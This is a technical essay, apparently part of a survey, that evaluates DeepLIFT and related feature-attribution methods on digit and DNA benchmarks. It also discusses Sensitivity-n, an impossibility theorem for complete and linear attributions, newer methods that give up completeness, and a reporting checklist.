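The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. It had no max-pooling layers, so the test did not require dividing a maximum's contribution among its inputs.

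The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for instance an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, the researchers subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 (20% of the image). They measured success by how far the log-odds moved from the original digit toward the target. They repeated the test on 1,000 images of the original digit.

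DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best among the backward-pass methods, and replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well with 5 steps as with 10, and no better than gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on this dataset. RevealCancel's advantage therefore probably comes from its handling of contributions that cancel.

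Like other deletion tests, this test favors scores computed with the same reference that fills the erased pixels, here a blank image. It can only remove strokes, so it suits changing an 8 into a 3 but not the reverse. Because it uses only the order of the score differences, multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would not change the result.

#### Finding two motifs

The second test used the simulated DNA with inserted GATA1 and TAL1 motifs. Each sequence had 200 letters and up to three copies of each motif. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned to predict whether a sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1 and whether it contained both.

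For each test sequence, the researchers found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 task and low scores for the GATA1 task. Better matches should get higher scores. For the task that requires both motifs, each motif should score higher when the other is present.

The methods failed in different ways:

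| Method | Main result |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | Gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 task and missed the cooperation between motifs |
| Gradient × input | Jumped abruptly at a certain match strength, so some weak matches scored too high |
| Integrated gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1 when the task required both motifs |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | Sometimes missed TAL1 when the task required both motifs |
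| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel everywhere | Found both motifs, with more noise |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the fully connected layer only | Found both motifs, with less noise |

Gradient × input also sometimes missed TAL1 on the task that required both motifs, meaning that it gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less in a sequence that contained both. Guided backpropagation showed the same abrupt jump.

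The misses resemble the bicycle example because a task that requires both motifs works much like a minimum, and methods that give all the credit to the scarcer one can leave the other with none. The noise resembles the example of the silent motif detector. Shrikumar and colleagues think the convolutional layers act as motif detectors, so a sum too low to activate a neuron there may be noise. They therefore used the Rescale rule in those layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines the evidence. The original DeepLIFT software uses this mixture by default for genomics.

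The mixture performed best on DNA, while using RevealCancel throughout performed best on digits, so the experiments don't support one rule for every network. The researchers also chose the mixture using the same simulation that showed its advantage, so that advantage is a reasonable hypothesis for real DNA but hasn't been independently confirmed by this result.

#### Later comparisons

Lundberg and Lee repeated the digit test on 20 random images, erasing 20% of the pixels to turn an 8 into a 3. The 2017 version of DeepLIFT did better than the original, which they took as evidence that scores closer to Shapley values work better. The sample is small, and their comparison with SHAP is uneven because they applied DeepLIFT to a normalized version of the pre-softmax scores but SHAP to the network's final output.

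Deng and colleagues judged fourteen methods by three principles: a method should account accurately for the change in output, assign joint effects correctly and use an unbiased reference. In their benchmarks on MNIST and ImageNet, methods that followed more of these principles tended to perform better. Both DeepLIFT rules satisfy the first two principles but not the third, so counting principles doesn't show which rule is better. Averaging the Rescale rule's scores over several references satisfies all three.

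*When Explanations Lie* (2019) compared DeepLIFT with seven other methods that modify the backward pass. Its sanity check was to replace the trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changed. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. DeepLIFT was the only one of the eight to pass. The check detects insensitivity to the weights, so it doesn't help to choose between (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) for the bicycle.

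## What a correct sum does and does not tell us about the model

DeepLIFT's scores must add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the input and the reference. The user already knows this difference from running the network on both, so anything new about the model has to come from the individual scores. The sum is also correct for a network with random weights, because DeepLIFT's rules guarantee it for any weights. Sarpong and Commey call a completeness check "trivial" as a test of methods that satisfy completeness by design.

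### Switching only some features back

Summation-to-delta concerns a single change, in which all features return to their reference values at once. Users often care about smaller changes, such as the loss of one motif from a DNA sequence. The two-ReLU network, y = 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3, shows that the scores may not predict their effects. The input is (2, 1), the reference is (0, 0) and the output starts at 6:

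| Features returned to 0 | New output | Fall in the output | Sum of their DeepLIFT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last row matches. No other method could match all three rows, because the first two require scores of 3 and 3, which add up to 6, while the last requires a total of 3.

Ancona and colleagues turned these comparisons into a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the fall in the output when those features are set to zero, the reference value. If n is the total number of features, this is summation-to-delta. If n is 1, each score must equal the fall when that feature alone is set to zero. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, since it uses exactly that fall as the score. In the example, it gives scores of 3 and 3, which don't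 add up to the fall when both features are set to zero, so it violates Sensitivity-2. DeepLIFT satisfies Sensitivity-2 in the same example but violates Sensitivity-1.

"Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" compares Occlusion-1, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n features to sum to the change in output when those features are removed together. The paper proves that all five methods satisfy this for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the data in question. In a linear model, the effects of any set of features add up. If two features interact, removing both has a different effect from the sum of the separate removals, so one score per feature can't match all three changes.

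Some of the methods also give correct partial sums for some nonlinear models. The proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features that interact, but x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear and has no interactions. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives scores of x₁² and x₂, so every partial sum is correct. Gradient × input fails because it gives x₁ a score of 2x₁² instead of x₁². Integrated gradients gives correct partial sums whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.

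#### Partial sums on trained networks

Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with integrated gradients on an LSTM as part of a wider test of how closely partial sums of the scores follow the output. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features, with n ranging from 1 to about 80% of the features. They calculated the correlations between the sums of the scores and the falls in the output, then averaged them over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks were small by current standards and classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

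On a shallow network for film reviews, all five methods gave the same scores, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. Each word contributed almost independently of the others in this network, yet it classified 87.3% of reviews correctly, as many as the LSTM in the same test. Occlusion-1 was best at finding the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets of features grew. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

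The difference between small and large sets also appeared in an image of a handwritten zero. Deleting pixels in Occlusion-1's order changed the output faster than integrated gradients' order for about the first 20 pixels, but had a smaller effect after that. Integrated gradients had given high scores to the empty middle of the zero, where many pixels together may matter a lot even though each matters little alone.

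Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling all the scores would not change it. A high correlation shows that sets with higher total scores tend to have larger effects, but the totals can still be far from the actual changes in output.

### The impossibility theorem

Sensitivity-n only covers changes that return features to their reference values. Someone who wants a cheaper insurance premium would rather know what happens if they drive a little less. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores of complete and linear methods may be no better than random guessing for such questions.

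Their proof constructs models with the same scores but different behavior near the input. The premium formula, 100 + 8a + 50b − 30c, can illustrate the idea. Suppose an insurer uses one of three formulas that treat claims and years as a customer in the same way but charge differently for distance:

| Formula | Price per 1,000 miles, up to 15,000 miles | Price per 1,000 miles, above 15,000 miles | Score for distance | Effect of driving 1,000 miles more |
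|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original) | $8 | $8 | 80 | +$8 |
| B | $16 | $0 | 80 | $0 |
| C | $20 | −$4 | 80 | −$4 |

With suitable constants, the reference driver, who covers 10,000 miles, pays $120 under all three formulas, and the applicant, who covers 20,000, pays $240. The scores are also the same under all three: 80, 100 and −60. But the applicant would pay slightly less by driving a little less under formula A and a little more under formula C, while a small change in mileage would make no difference under formula B.

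Every complete and linear method gives these scores. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, when the output is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Completeness means that this score equals the whole change in that function, which for distance is $80 under all three formulas.

The same construction can produce any score. If the price fell by $8 per 1,000 miles up to 15,000 miles and rose by $8 per 1,000 miles above that, distance would score zero, although the applicant's next 1,000 miles would add $8 to the price. So a feature can score zero even when small changes to it affect the output, and it can have a positive score even when raising it wouldn't raise the output.

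Suppose someone must decide from the scores alone whether the premium rises or falls with distance. Formulas A and C give the same scores, so this person answers "rises" with the same probability p for both. The answer is right with probability p for A, where the premium rises, and 1 − p for C, where it falls. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person guessed at random. The theorem generalizes this to any two behaviors near the input. The worst-case probabilities of recognizing each one correctly can't add up to more than 1.

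The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. It doesn't rule out such methods, since SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result differently, as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements at once.

#### Assumptions and average cases

The theorem also requires a rich enough set of possible models. ReLU networks qualify because large enough ones can represent any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't qualify, so if the applicant knows the formula is linear, a score of 80 for an extra 10,000 miles does mean $8 per 1,000 miles.

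Another assumption is that the reference, or at least one of several references, lies outside the range of changes in question. If the reference driver covered 19,000 miles, the scores for distance would be 8, 0 and −4, and the applicant could tell the formulas apart. But those scores are the differences between the premiums for 20,000 and 19,000 miles, which the applicant could get by running the model twice.

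The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models when the average of xⁿ over the references is between 1/2 and 1.

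The proof omits a term that is zero only if the references average zero. For n = 2, using −0.8 and 0.8 together as references gives the wrong sign for about 31% of the models, while using 0.8 alone gives the wrong sign for about 2%. Both choices meet the stated condition, so the claim needs the extra assumption.

### Whether the theorem applies to DeepLIFT

Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as a procedure that takes a function and returns scores. DeepLIFT's scores also depend on how the network computes the function, so their theorem does not strictly cover DeepLIFT.

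The conclusion still carries over to DeepLIFT. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, and a network can compute each function in a separate branch. Apart from constants, the branches for distance are

A: 8a

B: 16a − 16 · ReLU(a − 15)

C: 20a − 24 · ReLU(a − 15)

As a rises from 10 to 20, the ReLU's input rises from −5 to 5 and its output from 0 to 5, so the Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1/2. The multiplier for distance is then 8 in network A, 16 − 8 = 8 in B and 20 − 12 = 8 in C. The RevealCancel rule gives the same results because the ReLU has only one input. When a branch depends on a single feature, summation-to-delta requires DeepLIFT to assign the branch's whole change to that feature.

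The multiplier is thus the average change in output per unit of input over the whole change, whereas the plain gradient is the rate of change at the current input, which is 8, 0 or −4 here. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to detect reliably whether the output responds to small enough changes, although it violates completeness. The gradient is less useful for large changes. Under formula B, the gradient for distance is zero, but driving 8,000 fewer miles would save the applicant $48.

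The proof also assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but each position in a DNA sequence has only four possible letters. The theorem as proved therefore does not cover DNA sequences, DeepLIFT's main use. Interactions between features can still mislead biologists in a similar way, for example when a sequence contains two redundant copies of a motif.

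### Tests on trained networks

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were image collections. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random starting points. For 20 test examples, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs.

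The scores were compared with the answers to two questions. The first, known as recourse, is whether raising a feature gives a higher output than lowering it. The second is whether the output responds strongly to the feature, which matters when the model should ignore that feature, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs around the input). On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The researchers did not test DeepLIFT.

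The choice of reference may explain part of the result for images. The test sampled ten pixels, and most of a handwritten-digit image is black, so with a black reference, integrated gradients gives most pixels a score of zero. This doesn't explain the poor results on the tables. There, a reference with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at zero, but both were often close to guessing.

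### Accounting for a number and predicting a change

One defense of the sum is that it explains why two premiums differ. If the applicant asks, "Why do I pay $120 more than that driver?", the same answer is correct under formulas A, B and C: distance adds $80, claims add $100 and years as a customer subtract $60. The formulas differ only in how the applicant could pay less. Ancona and colleagues' distinction between global and local attributions supports this defense.

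The defense works as long as users ask only the first question, but many ask more. According to Sarpong and Commey, published papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. Attribution methods don't support this claim without strong extra assumptions. Under formula A, for example, raising distance by one unit (1,000 miles) adds $8, not $80.

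Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. But a Shapley value can be zero because effects cancel. Suppose a rule raises the ratio by 0.1 when applied alone and lowers it by 0.1 when a second rule is already in place. Its Shapley value is the average of the two effects, which is zero, even though the rule changes the ratio in both cases.

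Even if the shares are read only as accounting, they depend on the method when features interact. The features in the three premium formulas don't interact. If they did, a company could defend the statement "your premium is $120 higher" with the model alone, but to defend "$80 of that is due to distance" it would also have to defend its choice of method.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether driving slightly less would help, the applicant needs to run the model only once more, with 19,000 miles instead of 20,000.

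Other questions take more runs. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels of an X-ray, and the user wants to know whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with over 90% probability and never give a false alarm. For a single pixel, five evenly spaced values would be enough to distinguish a 1% effect from none. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so this approach suits questions about only a few features.

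DeepLIFT can suggest two candidate motifs to test directly in a sequence of 2,114 letters, where testing every pair of stretches would be impractical. A biologist can then run the network on four versions of the sequence: with both motifs, only the first, only the second and neither. If the output drops only when both are missing, the motifs are redundant. If removing either one lowers the output as much as removing both, the network needs both. This procedure can miss motifs with low scores, but it measures effects directly instead of relying on the scores to predict them.

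### Methods that give up completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and give zero to features that never affect the output. For a smooth model with features between 0 and 1, they prove that the scores equal the gradient times the feature's change, plus a remainder no larger than

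LdM/2

Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the method's scores respond to changes in the model. For a linear model, M is zero, so all these methods agree with the gradient. For a nearly linear model, the remainder is small, and the scores help predict the effects of small changes.

They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the bends. But as the smoothed network gets closer to the original, its curvature at the bends increases, so the upper bound on the remainder grows without limit. The remainder can be large even with a single bend. In Formula C, the gradient times the change is −4 × 10 = −40, but the score is 80.

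Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity from the original axioms. They choose scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then combine those scores to get scores for any continuous model. With one choice, each feature's score is the model's average output when that feature is held at its current value and the others vary over all their values. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0.5), with both features ranging from 0 to 1, the scores are 1.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5, although the output is 1.5. If a model always outputs 3, every feature scores 3. These scores are average predictions, so the user has to compare them at different values of a feature to see its effect.

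#### Learning scores for a task

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the scores to do well at a task the user defines. It ranks internal components of a language model, such as attention heads, for a whole dataset, whereas DeepLIFT usually scores input features for one prediction.

At each training step, the method chooses a random number k and mostly preserves the k components with the highest scores. It moves the others toward their values on a contrasting input, then adjusts the scores to help the model keep its original answer. How much a component is preserved can only increase with k, so smaller sets nest inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

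The scores start at zero, and by the paper's formula, each step of plain gradient descent changes them by amounts that add up to zero. Their total therefore stays at zero however much the output changes, so the scores do not divide up the change in output.

Arora and colleagues evaluated the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of models and tasks. It scored 5.6 on the official test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked components keep their original values. A partial network can prefer that answer more strongly than the full network does, so a score above 1 doesn't mean the ranking explains more than the whole model.

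The researchers therefore added a second measure, based on how often small sets of components are enough to preserve the answer. On this measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component. When they chose small values of k more often, their method moved ahead, but its score on the first measure fell.

They give two reasons why the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method. The first is that only the order of the scores matters. This is not enough by itself, since ranking the scores of a complete method only discards information and can't distinguish formulas A and C. The second, which they consider much more important, is that they optimize the scores directly for the user's task. Their experiments suggest that how the scores are trained matters too, because two older methods that also learn which components to keep, without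 constraining the sum, performed worse.

### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution, which they describe as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For DeepLIFT scores on DNA, the entries could look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The network, its training data and the logit explained |
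| Features and display | Single letters, with positive and negative scores |
| Reference | 20 shuffled copies of each sequence |
| Meaning of an absent feature | The letter at the same position in the reference |
| Path or sampling design | Equal weight for all 20 references |
| Axioms satisfied and violated | Summation-to-delta, but not implementation invariance |
| Approximation and randomness | The random seed for shuffling and the largest gap in the sum |
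| Sanity check | How much the scores change when the weights are random |
| Faithfulness or stability | The change in output after replacing high-scoring motifs |
| Known failure modes | Redundant motifs, which may have no effect when removed singly |

Only two of the ten entries mention the sum. The checklist has no separate item for the rule that passes scores back through the network, although the survey lists this rule among the five choices that define a method. DeepLIFT users should also report whether they used the Rescale or RevealCancel rule, in which layers, and with which software.
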